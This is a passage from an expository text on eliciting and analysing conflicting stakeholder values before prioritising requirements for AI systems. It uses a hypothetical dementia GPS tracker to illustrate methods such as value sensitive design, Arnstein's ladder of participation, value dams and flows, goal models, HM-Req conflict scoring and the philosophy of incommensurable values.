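# Finding conflicting stakeholder demands on an AI system before deciding which come first

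## What it means to bring out conflicts before ranking them

An AI system usually affects many more people than its users, and those people often want things that no single design can fully deliver. Researchers in human-computer interaction, responsible AI and participatory AI (in which affected people help shape the system) have methods for finding such conflicts before anyone decides which demands take priority. Some methods can be carried out at a desk with only a list of the people concerned. Others involve interviews, surveys, juries of lay people or controlled experiments. Most of the vocabulary is older than today's AI, and authors use it loosely, so this section starts by defining the terms.

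### The terms, on one example

This example is invented, though some of its details will come from studies of real people and similar devices. A company plans to sell a tracking bracelet for people with dementia. The bracelet reports where the wearer is, and its software learns the wearer's usual routes and raises an alarm when a walk looks unusual. Family carers want the wearer to be safe, wearers want to go out unobserved, and a care provider, whose staff answer the alarms, wants fewer emergencies.

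All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system, are affected by it or have a say over it. Direct stakeholders operate the system, as carers do when they check the map. Indirect stakeholders are affected by it without operating it. If the bracelet has no button or screen, the wearer may be an indirect stakeholder, even though the system exists to follow them. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006), in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe a similar case in computerised medical records, which designers often built with insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and with too little regard for patients' privacy. They add that one person can belong to several groups. A daughter who looks after her father and also works for the care provider has two sets of reasons to care about the tracker, and these may conflict.

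They define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". A requirement states what a system must or must not do. Privacy is a value, and "the tracker must not store past locations" is a requirement. Turning a value into a requirement takes judgement. *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia* (Strobl, Sakowsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in which 17 Germans heard experts and then worked out recommendations together over several online meetings. The jurors agreed that tracking intrudes on privacy, but they could not agree on how precisely a device should locate its wearer. Some wanted 100 metres, some 10 metres, and some as much precision as possible.

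Whether a requirement is good also depends on the system's application context, which is its particular use, place, people and institution. The jurors, for example, asked for devices that carers and wearers could adapt to either a village where everyone knows the wearer or a city with heavy traffic.

Elicitation is finding out what stakeholders want, fear and refuse to accept, and why. Prioritisation is deciding which demand to put first when a design cannot meet both.

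### Three forms of value tension

A value tension arises when no available design fully serves all the relevant values at once. In the standard short account of where such tensions arise, Christiane Grünloh, Naomi Jacobs and Ibo van de Poel distinguish tensions within one person, between people, and within a single value. Their account is part of Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*.

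Their example of a tension within one person is somebody who values both privacy and security. Studies of people with dementia describe this tension. In *Sometimes it feels like thinking in syrup* (2020), a study of people with young-onset dementia, all the participants carried smartphones when they went out so that their families could find them. One man could not see why he was not allowed an implanted chip when animals can have one. The participants recognised that this reassurance meant giving up some autonomy, but they accepted the loss because they dreaded even more the humiliation of having police and helicopters search for them. A person's priorities can also change over time. In *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia* (2014), a feasibility study for a trial of GPS locators, three participants worried at first about feeling watched and being reminded of their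 condition. By the follow-up interview, one of them found the device reassuring.

Most readers will think first of tensions between people. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany about two versions of a GPS bracelet, one that sends the wearer's location all the time and one that sends a signal only when the wearer leaves a set area. Many carers would limit the wearer's privacy and independence for safety, while some people with dementia would accept less safety to keep their privacy. But people with dementia also disagreed among themselves. Others turned down the extra independence because they feared accidents or getting lost, and preferred human company. The interviewees were reacting to short illustrated stories, not to a bracelet they had worn, and nearly all of those with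 dementia were at an early stage. The study is therefore good evidence that these positions exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

A tension can also arise within a single value, as when respecting one person's autonomy gets in the way of respecting another's. With the tracker, the wearer's freedom to walk alone depends on somebody being ready to respond, and Löbe and Petersen report that some carers feared having to be constantly alert.

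People who write about such devices often sum up the conflict as safety against empowerment, meaning an increase in a person's ability to decide and act for themselves. The evidence doesn't support the division this implies, with carers wanting safety and wearers wanting empowerment. A carer in the GPS feasibility study said that her relative could now do things on his own because he had the tracker. A man with dementia in Löbe and Petersen's study said that if a family tells someone to keep away from the lake and he keeps going there, the tracker will show it and reproaches will follow. The same location data can give one person more freedom and another less, depending on who sees it and what they do next.

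Strobl and colleagues' jurors disagreed about what "autonomy" means. The larger group thought that a tracker increases autonomy because it lets people walk alone in reasonable safety. A smaller group understood autonomy as doing as one pleases without outside interference or control, and under that definition surveillance cannot increase it. Both groups could have ranked autonomy first without noticing that they meant different things by it.

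Friedman, Kahn and Borning advise designers to treat most value conflicts as constraints on possible designs rather than as either/or choices. The bracelet that signals only at a boundary is one such design, since it gives carers less information and wearers more privacy. Other conflicts may not be resolvable this way, and some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them.

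### Why the order matters

Before anyone can rank demands, somebody has to list the options, word them and decide whom to ask, and each of these choices affects the outcome. Suppose the tracker company skips elicitation and asks 200 family carers to rank "safety", "privacy" and "low price". Safety comes first, so the company ships the bracelet that reports location all the time. Even if the arithmetic is correct (the section on surveys works through a Borda count, which awards points by rank, on this same tracker), no wearer took part and the boundary-alert version was never on the list. The word "privacy" may also have misled, since a carer might read it as data security while a wearer thinks of the lake. The company couldn't detect these problems from the ranking alone and would have to reopen the whole exercise to find them.

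People knew long before AI that a closed list of options can do damage. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) described surveys, paid for with American anti-poverty funds, that repeatedly "documented" that poor mothers most wanted tot-lots, small play areas for young children. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible, and had assumed that a small request stood a better chance. Arnstein argued that if they had known free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might not have ranked play areas so high.

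The wording of a question can hide what a stakeholder wants, and this is easy to miss. Friedman, Kahn and Borning imagine an older person who reacts badly to a home video system that lets the family look in. When an interviewer asks why, the person explains that the family may know somebody is visiting, so that they don't worry, but not who the visitor is. If the interviewer had only asked the person to accept or reject "video monitoring", the person would have refused and the reason would have gone unrecorded. The reason suggests a different product, one that shows the family that the person has company but hides the visitor's identity.

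The same authors describe an experiment that shows why the list of people matters. Researchers put large screens in offices to show live video of a plaza outside, and studied whether the view benefited office workers' health, emotional well-being and creativity. Then they noticed that the people walking through the plaza were on camera without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men objected to the loss of privacy, and men in the plaza worried more about some uses of the images than men who had watched the screen. If only office workers had ranked the values, privacy would have had little chance of coming up as a serious objection.

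Such omissions are common in machine learning projects, partly because indirect stakeholders are hard to recruit. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in such projects. The organisers chose the participants, usually starting with the intended users. One, asked about a diagnostic tool, said that the field was nowhere near having patients take part in developing the algorithm. Several liked to start by showing people a working model, because few could imagine one in the abstract. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that opening a meeting with a demonstration may rule out the option of not using machine learning at all.

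An important view can come up late even in a careful process. In Strobl and colleagues' jury, early discussion concentrated on relief for carers, and the jurors began to focus more on people with dementia only about halfway through. The view that freedom of movement is an inalienable right emerged only when the jurors began preparing their final document, so a vote after the second meeting would have missed it. The jury had no members with dementia, because the organisers judged the tasks and technical demands too complex, and more time would not have made up for their absence.

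One fair objection is that elicitation has no natural end. Friedman, Kahn and Borning concede that for some designs one could probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to prioritise people whom the system affects strongly, and large groups whom it affects somewhat. This rule already ranks people, if not demands. One of Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees went further and insisted that innovation "is not a consensus-building process". Elicitation therefore can never be fully separated from prioritisation. A project team can still postpone choosing between demands until it has looked for people and designs it has missed, and it can record whom it left out.

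### Where the methods come from

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, in joint projects between researchers and trade unions. The unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers responded by treating technology as a tool under the control of skilled workers, and by making design a process in which designers learn about the work and workers learn what the technology could do. The founders saw workplaces as full of conflicts that design cannot solve but that a design process has to handle. Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that the tradition has since drifted from empowering workers towards improving products, and that it often concentrates on users at the expense of everyone else a system affects.

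Value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, widened the range of stakeholders to include indirect ones. Its practitioners cycle repeatedly through conceptual work (who is affected, and which values are at stake), empirical studies of people, and technical work on what a given mechanism makes easy or hard. In an early project on web browser cookies, Friedman and others began with criteria for informed consent, such as disclosure and voluntariness. While testing a redesigned browser, they found that they needed another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may start to answer by rote. The next section explains the tradition's own technique for handling tensions, value dams and flows. Value sensitive design has been weaker on power. The 2021 *Eight grand challenges* paper, written largely from inside the tradition, admits that the tradition's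 projects had mostly not addressed power directly.

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do. It grew out of a concern that misunderstanding what the customer needs costs far more to fix in finished software than on paper. "Elicitation" and "prioritisation" are standard terms in the field. Analysts interview the people concerned, write down requirements that a programmer can build and a tester can check, look for contradictions, and negotiate over what goes into the next version. This gives the field a precision that talk about values often lacks. Deriving concrete design requirements from values is still difficult, though, and Friedman and colleagues list it among the open problems of value sensitive design.

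### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Asking people what they want does not oblige anyone to act on the answer. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, its programme for poor neighbourhoods. She held that participation means power, and ranked it on a ladder of eight rungs by how much citizens could determine the result. Researchers now use her ladder to grade AI projects. The right-hand column below applies the ladder to the constructed tracker.

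| Rung | What citizens get | On the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation (non-participation) | Seats on a committee that exists to engineer their support | Wearers lend their names to a board with no function |
| 2. Therapy (non-participation) | Activities meant to "cure" them | Wearers attend a class on accepting the bracelet |
| 3. Informing (tokenism) | Information, usually with no channel for reply | A leaflet comes with the device |
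| 4. Consultation (tokenism) | A hearing, with no assurance that it counts | The company surveys wearers |
| 5. Placation (tokenism) | A right to advise, while others decide | Two wearers sit on a panel of twelve |
| 6. Partnership (citizen power) | Power to negotiate and trade | Company and wearers must both approve the alarm rules |
| 7. Delegated power (citizen power) | A majority of the deciding seats | Wearers can outvote the company on the rules |
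| 8. Citizen control (citizen power) | Full managerial power | A wearers' association runs the service |

By this measure, most participatory AI ranks low. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Corbett and colleagues graded recent research in 2023 and found that most of it informs or consults people. *The Right to AI* (2025) places traditional AI practice at informing or consultation at best, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) classifies user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they create no enforceable right of influence. By contrast, Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 projects and found that community-led work, co-design and governance roles dominate. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for affected people to influence decisions, which excludes much of the work that would rank low.

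Arnstein knew that the ladder simplifies. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc. The second caveat matters here because the ladder measures how much power a group has, not how well anyone has looked for conflicts within or beyond it. In one of her examples, planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Arnstein classes this as consultation, a token rung, yet it brought out a need that the planners had missed and changed the plan. Conversely, a wearers' association with full control of the tracker would be on the top rung but could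 still overlook the friend whose address keeps appearing in the location log.

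## Finding conflicts by analysis

A team can find many conflicts before it meets any stakeholders, using only a description of the system, a list of its stakeholders and a draft of the requirements. This work takes little effort and gives the team better questions for interviews and workshops. But a team working alone can find only conflicts between people, goals and values that somebody has thought to write down.

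### Stakeholder analysis and value scenarios

Work in value sensitive design usually begins with a list of stakeholders. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) advises teams to name as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can before deciding which to focus on. The team then defines each group and works through the awkward cases. For example, some planners who use UrbanSim, a computer simulation for comparing land use and transport policies, also live in the area they are planning.

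For each group, the team writes down likely benefits and harms and matches them to values. Some matches are obvious, such as matching an invasion of privacy to the value of privacy, but others take more thought. A companion robot may be good for a person's psychological welfare, but it also raises questions about accountability and about whether the robot deserves moral consideration. The team then defines each important value in a few sentences and looks for values that conflict. Friedman and colleagues also want a team to give its reasons for leaving a group out, which makes the omission easier to challenge later.

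This procedure has a fair chance of finding the friend whose address keeps appearing in the dementia tracker's location log, provided somebody asks whose whereabouts the log reveals as well as who wears the bracelet. Systems used in shared physical space often affect people who never open the app. In *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) list neighbours who put up with noise from short-term lets, pedestrians who compete with hired e-scooters for space, and residents of quiet streets where navigation apps send extra traffic. They suggest looking for stakeholders by imagining who shares a particular place with whom, and they applied the idea to e-scooter hire in Melbourne.

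A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Designers have long written scenarios about one user completing one task, but a value scenario also covers people who don't use the system and the effects of many people using it for years. For the tracker, a team might write about a town where most people with dementia wear one. The police there have come to expect a location whenever somebody goes missing, and a family that turned down the bracelet has to explain why. The story shows a social pressure to accept tracking, which a team could easily miss if it considered only one carer and one wearer.

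*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) describes a 2010 project on phone software for tracking teenagers, in which Czeskis and colleagues drafted about 20 value scenarios before speaking to any families. They then asked parents to imagine first that their own child used the software, and then that the parent of their child's friend used it. In the second case, the parent is an indirect stakeholder, whose child may be caught up in someone else's tracking. Other researchers have had stakeholders write the scenarios, including homeless young people who wrote about mobile phones and safety.

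Most of the evidence for these two methods comes from projects like this one, in which researchers used a method and reported what they found. These reports show that the methods are workable, but not how many conflicts a team would have found without them or how many it still missed. *Eight grand challenges*, by Friedman and colleagues, lists evaluating value sensitive design as an open problem.

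### Value dams and flows

Once a team has a list of possible features and some data on stakeholders' views of them, it can use value dams and flows to narrow the list. A dam is a feature that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team removes it. A flow is a feature that a good percentage find appealing, and the team gives it prominence among the features that remain. The method therefore includes a rule for settling conflicts as well as a way to find them, because the team puts strong opposition from a few stakeholders ahead of a feature's appeal to many.

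Miller and colleagues introduced the method in 2007 while designing CodeCOOP, a system for employees of a large software corporation to share code and answer each other's questions. The values involved included privacy, anonymity and reputation. An employee might want to ask a basic question without looking foolish, while a colleague might want to know whose answer to rely on. The team surveyed stakeholders about particular features. Friedman and Hendry explain that asking people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust, has often proved less useful. They prefer to ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree with a specific statement, such as that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.

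Miller's team applied dams and flows to company policy as well as to software. The software design let people post anonymously and gave feedback on how often people used a contribution. The team also worked on management policy, including whether contributions would earn any reward in annual performance reviews. Anonymous posting protects people who ask questions but could deprive contributors of credit, and a change in software alone might not help both groups. The project shows that a company can use the method on a real product, but one project is weak evidence that the method finds the right dams.

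Researchers have since used this method elsewhere. In a study of security for implanted heart devices, patients saw rough mock-ups, including a bracelet and a tattoo that carried the device's password, and the researchers put aside the approaches that patients found objectionable. In the project on tracking teenagers, some dams covered only part of a feature. For example, collecting some data about teenagers was acceptable if parents could see the data only in an emergency.

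Friedman and colleagues say that how many objections should make a dam is an open research question, and report that researchers have used a rule of thumb of around 7 to 10 per cent. They give no figure for a flow. In practice, whoever runs the analysis chooses both numbers, and the method does not require that person to consult the stakeholders about them.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the threshold. Suppose the tracker company surveys 180 carers and 20 wearers, and treats strong opposition from 7 per cent of the sample, or 14 people, as a dam. If 12 wearers strongly oppose the live map, the map stays, because they are 60 per cent of wearers but only 6 per cent of the sample. If 14 carers strongly oppose a button that lets the wearer pause tracking, the button is removed, although they are fewer than 8 per cent of carers. The rule appears to protect minorities, but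 here it lets a small minority of carers overrule wearers, while a majority of wearers cannot block the map.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues make this criticism more generally in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*. They argue that dams and flows relies on aggregating responses and ignores differences in power and ethically relevant differences between groups. They give no data, but the arithmetic supports their argument. Counting each group separately would reveal the wearers' opposition to the live map, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to count and how much weight to give each group's dam.

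### Viewpoints, goal models and WinWin

Requirements engineers have long known that different people will give them requirements that contradict each other. In the early 1990s, Anthony Finkelstein, Bashar Nuseibeh and others developed an approach based on viewpoints, in which the analyst keeps a separate partial description of the system for each role or perspective and checks the descriptions against one another. The analyst can record contradictions and continue working without resolving them first.

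In the carers' viewpoint, the tracker reports the wearer's location at all times, while in the wearer's viewpoint it reports a location only outside an agreed area. An analyst who compares the two will see that they conflict over what should happen on an ordinary walk to the shop. Merging everything into one document at the start would probably have produced a sentence such as "the system reports location when appropriate", which everybody can accept because it leaves open when reporting is appropriate.

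A viewpoint shows what somebody wants, but often not why. Goal models add the reasons. The analyst puts a goal at the top of a diagram and splits it into smaller goals by repeatedly asking how people could achieve it. Some of the smaller goals must all be met, while others are alternatives. Asking "why?" about a smaller goal leads back up the diagram. The analyst also marks where an option that helps one goal hurts another.

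The carers' goal is to find the wearer quickly if the wearer gets lost. To do this, they have to notice that something is wrong and learn where the wearer is. They can notice in at least three ways. The wearer's goal is to go out unobserved, which splits into having nobody watch ordinary walks and having nobody keep a record of past routes.

| Way to notice | Effect on noticing trouble | Effect on unwatched walks | Effect on having no record of routes |
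|---|---|---|---|
| Live map | Helps if a carer is looking | Hurts | Depends on whether the company stores the data |
| Alarm for unusual walks | Helps, with some false alarms | Helps until an alarm | Hurts, because the software has to learn the routes |
| Signal at a boundary | Helps only if the wearer leaves the area | Helps inside the area | Helps if the device discards locations inside it |

The table breaks "safety against privacy" into smaller disputes. The live map conflicts with unwatched walks, but carers can notice trouble without one. The alarm for unusual walks removes that conflict but creates one about records. The boundary signal avoids both conflicts but misses anyone who gets lost two streets from home. Under all three options, carers need a location once an alarm goes off. If the lake is outside the boundary, the man who keeps walking there will still be in conflict with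 his family. No option in the table resolves that conflict, so the team should take it to the people concerned.

In a 2020 framework, Perera and colleagues combined goal models with a standard list of human values and marked each link between a requirement and a value as positive or negative. An analyst can then work out how far a set of design choices satisfies each stakeholder's values. The result depends on the accuracy of the links, and the analyst usually has to judge whether a feature "helps" or "hurts" a value.

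Barry Boehm's WinWin method handles the remaining conflicts through negotiation. Each party states its win conditions, the results it needs to consider the project a success. When two conditions conflict, the parties record an issue, propose options and look for an agreement they can all accept. For the tracker, a carer's win condition might be to hear within ten minutes that the wearer is lost, and the wearer's might be that nobody sees ordinary walks. The issue is then the live map, one option is a boundary signal, and the agreement might add that the wearer helps draw the boundary.

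Boehm and colleagues tried WinWin in the late 1990s with teams of graduate students at the University of Southern California, who specified multimedia services for the university's library. This tested whether people can follow the procedure, but librarians and students have much less to fear from each other than a wearer may have from a family or a care provider. WinWin works only for parties who take part. Somebody would have to invite the friend who appears in the location log, and a person with dementia might need an advocate to negotiate with a company.

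### HM-Req and its conflict score

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) calculates how likely two stakeholders are to clash over a requirement. Its framework is for machines, such as drones and factory robots, that have to monitor the people around them. Monitoring keeps people safe, but the same data can show managers which employees are working slowly.

Experts first pick out by hand the requirements in an existing document that involve collecting data about people. An analyst then rewrites each of these in a controlled language, a form of English with a fixed sentence structure and 87 permitted verbs. Every sentence ends with a list of the stakeholders it concerns. In the factory example, the original requirement is that the location of shop floor workers "shall be tracked (GPS)" in dangerous areas. The rewritten version specifies that the system does the tracking, when it does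 so, what it tracks and by what means, and lists the worker, the manager and the product owner as stakeholders.

Each stakeholder then attaches a value to the requirement, with a sentence explaining the choice. Pfister and colleagues assume this happens in workshops. The values come from a list of 56 that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, along with a map based on how they correlate with one another. Values close together on the map tend to be compatible, and those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

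The score is the straight-line distance between two values on this map. If one value lies at (x₁, y₁) and the other at (x₂, y₂), the distance is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

Pfister and colleagues normalise the distances so that scores run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (the greatest conflict). Dividing each distance by the largest one on the map would do this.

In the example, the worker chooses freedom because they don't want to be identified while the system tracks them. The manager chooses authority because the system could show who was accountable for an accident. The product owner chooses a value concerning the workers' health and protection. As a pair, the worker and the manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of all possible scores, while the manager and the product owner score about 0.27. An analyst preparing a meeting would therefore start with the worker and the manager, and with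 whether the system has to identify individuals at all. A system that only warns whoever is in the danger zone might satisfy the product owner without giving the manager a list of names.

The score of 0.55 measures how far apart "freedom" and "authority" lie on Schwartz's general map of human values. Pfister and colleagues say it suggests a high chance of conflict, but it isn't a probability. The calculation uses no information about GPS or factories, so two people who chose the same pair of values for any other system would get the same score. Pfister and colleagues call the score a "naïve baseline" and intend it for deciding which conflicts to discuss first, not for resolving them. They lacked the data behind Schwartz's map, so they used distances between the published positions, which they concede makes the measurement imprecise.

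They also warn that a low score doesn't show that conflict is absent. For example, the manager and product owner score 0.27, and both may favour tracking. But if workers expect the manager to use it to assign blame, they may leave the tracker in a locker, where it protects nobody. Likewise, a high score doesn't make a requirement unacceptable. The German jurors from the previous section disagreed over what autonomy means, but if two of them had both chosen "freedom" for a tracker, they would have scored exactly 0.

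HM-Req's prototype dashboard colours each requirement a deeper red as the average conflict score across its pairs of stakeholders rises. This average can hide a sharp conflict: ten stakeholders form 45 pairs, and if one pair scores 0.9 while the other 44 score 0.1, the average is only about 0.12. A careful analyst would still find the conflict in the detailed view, which lists every pair. The tool currently compares stakeholders only within one requirement, so it would miss a clash between, say, the worker's value on a tracking rule and the manager's on a rule about storing data.

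The controlled language has been tested more thoroughly. Pfister and colleagues built it from 92 real requirements and tried it on 84 others from datasets they had not used to build it. They could express 66 of these fully, 15 partly and 3 not at all. They also tried it on 20 requirements for a drone system, most of which a language model had drafted and experts had checked, and could express all of them at least partly. These tests checked whether an analyst can write requirements in the language, but not whether the score finds conflicts.

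The evidence for the score comes from a survey of 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, and an interview with one expert. The respondents looked at the dashboard and rewrote two requirements in the controlled language, though several made mistakes in the rewriting. Sixteen thought the dashboard was quite or extremely likely to make conflicts easier to detect, and 14 thought it was quite or extremely likely to make discussions more effective. Ten would use it in early workshops, but two others thought that was too soon because requirements change so quickly at that stage. The expert, a researcher who normally collects requirements as informal text, said that previous projects had included no formal analysis of ethical or privacy conflicts.

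This is an encouraging first reaction from the people who might operate such a tool, but the dashboard's accuracy is untested because nobody compared its scores with conflicts that real workers and managers went on to have. Pfister and colleagues say that studies in real projects are still needed. In a fairly simple study, researchers could calculate scores before a series of workshops, keep them from the participants, and count how many of the arguments that followed were about high-scoring pairs.

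### Searching a model for conflicts

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes having software search for conflicts in a model of road traffic. The model represents each road user by its available actions, its goals in order of priority, and its beliefs, which may be wrong. A conflict arises when, given those beliefs, no course of action clearly meets the goals better than the alternatives. For example, two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road both want to go first and avoid a crash, so they have a conflict until one yields. Including beliefs lets the analyst separate real conflicts from cases in which a solution exists but the road users don't know about it. More information alone might resolve those cases.

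Rakow and colleagues describe five steps. Developers make rough assumptions about what stakeholders value and build a simplified model of how the vehicle and other road users interact. They then use simulation or reachability analysis (a systematic search through the states a system can reach) to generate conflicts. They show the resulting scenarios to stakeholders, revise the model, and repeat the search until the model matches what stakeholders expect.

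Rakow and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who feels intimidated when an automated vehicle passes too closely. Developers first model the vehicle as giving little weight to cyclists' comfort, so that the search finds many problems. It finds passes that are legal but uncomfortable. The developers then show cyclists these passes with different lighting and road surfaces, and the cyclists might mention splashing water or noise. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no trial with cyclists.

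A search like this can find combinations that people would overlook, and in principle it can check far more of them than any workshop could. But it can only search what is in the model. If the developers left out puddles, the search could not find a complaint about being splashed. In the example, the cyclists supply that information. Rakow and colleagues accept that design work will miss some conflicts, and suggest that people also report bad behaviour once vehicles are on the road, so that developers can compare the reports with the vehicles' logs. But a log, too, may lack the detail needed to explain a complaint.

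### Who supplies the categories

In all these methods the analyst provides much of the vocabulary, deciding for example that "carers" are one group, that a live map "hurts" privacy, or that comfort is a goal in the traffic model. Designers bring their own preferences to such decisions. In the UrbanSim project they tended to favour environmental protection, although the project had committed itself to treating economic development and other concerns even-handedly. Friedman and colleagues report that the project scheduled regular design reviews to keep the designers' preferences separate from this commitment. Such reviews are sensible, but reviewers who share the designers' assumptions may not notice those assumptions.

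The dispute has been sharpest over ready-made lists of values. In 2009 Le Dantec and colleagues argued from three case studies that value sensitive design relied too heavily on fixed classifications and so had trouble capturing values specific to a particular setting. According to Kegalle and colleagues, Le Dantec's group proposed reversing the usual order, so that researchers study people's lives first and form concepts afterwards. Kegalle and colleagues also cite research on long-distance relationships among Arabic speakers, which found that the meaning of privacy, trust and intimacy depended heavily on culture. An analyst who didn't know this would think a list that included "privacy" was complete.

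Defenders of lists reply that a list is only a prompt. Friedman and Hendry concede that any list is incomplete, and that people can misuse one to entrench some values over others that matter as much or more. But they argue that a list helps a team get started, and that it makes values a legitimate subject in a company where people rarely discuss them. They recommend combining it with methods in which stakeholders raise values themselves. Some of the pressure for change came from Alan Borning, one of the tradition's founders, who wrote with Michael Muller in 2012 that researchers should acknowledge cultural differences, give participants more say and make their own judgements explicit.

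The reply is convincing when people are free to add to the list or ignore it. It is much weaker for HM-Req, where the list is also the measuring instrument. A value that isn't among Schwartz's 56 has no position on the map, so it can't have a score. The factory worker, who is worried about privacy, has to express that worry as "freedom" before the calculation can start. The worker's written explanation preserves the original concern, so an analyst should read it before looking at the score. Pfister and colleagues suggest that language models could one day generate both the values and the explanations from profiles of typical stakeholders. That would save work but take away the worker's chance to tell the analyst that the categories are wrong.

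## Arguments over whether disagreement should be resolved

Some of the methods in the previous section, such as WinWin and value dams and flows, include a way to resolve a conflict. But writers on design, philosophy and politics disagree about whether conflicts between stakeholders should be resolved at all. Some expect better technology to remove them. Others would settle them by counting preferences or following a fair procedure, and still others hold that certain conflicts are permanent and should stay in view. A team's position affects what it needs to find out, because inventing a way out of a conflict takes different information from holding a vote on it.

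### Designing the conflict away

*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) starts from a situation that the economist Timur Kuran named moral overload. A person has several feasible options and several values, and each value sets a minimum that an acceptable option must reach. The options that reach every minimum form the "moral opportunity set". If this set is empty, the person will violate some value whatever they choose. The carer and the wearer in the WinWin example would be in this position if the only tracker on sale had a live map, because one minimum would go unmet whether or not the family bought it.

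The usual response is to decide which value matters more. Van den Hoven and his co-authors point out that even a well-justified choice leaves a "moral residue", the guilt or regret over the unfulfilled duty. They adopt the philosopher Ruth Marcus's principle that people should act so that, when they have two obligations, they can meet both. They conclude that engineers have a responsibility to enlarge the set of feasible options. One of their examples is a parent who feels obliged to go to a new neighbour's party but has a baby to look after and no babysitter. A baby monitor lets the parent do both. The boundary-alert bracelet may likewise let the tracker family meet both demands, at least while the wearer doesn't get lost inside the boundary.

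The best reason to take this position seriously is that an early ranking can lock in a loss that somebody could have avoided. A company that has just learned that its customers put safety above privacy has little reason to pay for developing a boundary alert. Van den Hoven and colleagues also think that stating a conflict openly can drive invention. They credit Germany's advanced environmental technology partly to the Green Party's insistence on reconciling growth with protecting the environment. (They date the party's influence to the 1960s, but it was founded in 1980, so the example needs better history.)

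"Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" raises the main objections to its own proposal that innovation can resolve value conflicts. A technical solution may address only the technical part of a problem. World hunger, for example, is arguably more about the distribution of food, income and land than about production. New technology also creates new conflicts. Nuclear power can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years, and prenatal tests give parents a painful choice that earlier generations didn't have. The paper therefore claims moral progress only for innovations that improve matters on every relevant value, which is a demanding test.

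An invention removes a conflict only if it meets the minimums people have stated. Some of the German jurors held that surveillance can never increase autonomy. If a wearer who agrees with them insists on no tracking at all, no bracelet will meet that minimum.

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conflicts between values from disagreements between stakeholders about values. For example, sustainability and safety conflict in car design because a lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with safety features such as airbags. A lighter airbag might ease that conflict, but it would do little to settle disagreements between stakeholders about whether sustainability is relevant to the car, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires of this design.

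Designers can sometimes make progress by reconsidering what a value means. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy: keeping information secret, controlling who gets it, and sharing it only where people find that appropriate, as when a patient tells a doctor something but not an employer. For the tracker, secrecy would mean collecting as little location data as possible, control would mean letting the wearer decide who sees the map, and the third conception might allow a daughter to see it but not an insurer. A family that can't agree on secrecy might agree on control. But redefining a value can also weaken a requirement. Van den Hoven and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always weakens it. Similarly, a wearer who wanted nobody to know where they were gets less privacy than they asked for if they are given a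 consent screen instead.

Van de Poel now accepts that designers will never be able to resolve all ethical issues through design. He also says there seem to be few good examples of projects that dealt with many values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated. The case for designing conflicts away therefore rests mostly on individual inventions that worked, and nobody knows how often such attempts fail.

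### Incommensurable values

If no new design removes a conflict, a team may try to rank the options it has. The main philosophical reason to doubt that it always can is that some values may be incommensurable. Two values may lack a common unit of measurement, but Van den Hoven and colleagues think the greater obstacle is that more of one value sometimes cannot make up for less of another, just as no amount of money compensates for losing a dear friend.

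Under a widely accepted definition given by de Fine Licht (2025) in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, two items are incommensurable if it isn't determinately true that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they are equally good. Two options aren't necessarily equal when neither is better, and philosophers have a simple test for this. If the live map and the boundary alert were equal, a slightly longer battery life would make the boundary alert better. Many people who cannot choose between the two would still be unable to choose after the battery improved, which suggests that the options were never equal.

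This matters whenever a team combines several values into one score. Suppose a panel gives the live map 9 for safety and 2 for privacy, and gives the boundary alert 5 and 7. With equal weights, the boundary alert wins by 12 to 11. If a point of safety counts for 1.5 points of privacy, the live map wins by 15.5 to 14.5. The order reverses at a safety weight of 1.25. If safety and privacy are incommensurable, there may be no fact that makes 1.2 more correct than 1.3. The ranking then depends on a decision by whoever set the weight, and a reader who sees only the totals won't know that.

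Incommensurability doesn't make every option as good as any other. De Fine Licht describes three ways to shorten a list without ranking all of it:

- **Dominance.** The team drops an option that is worse than another in one respect and better in none.
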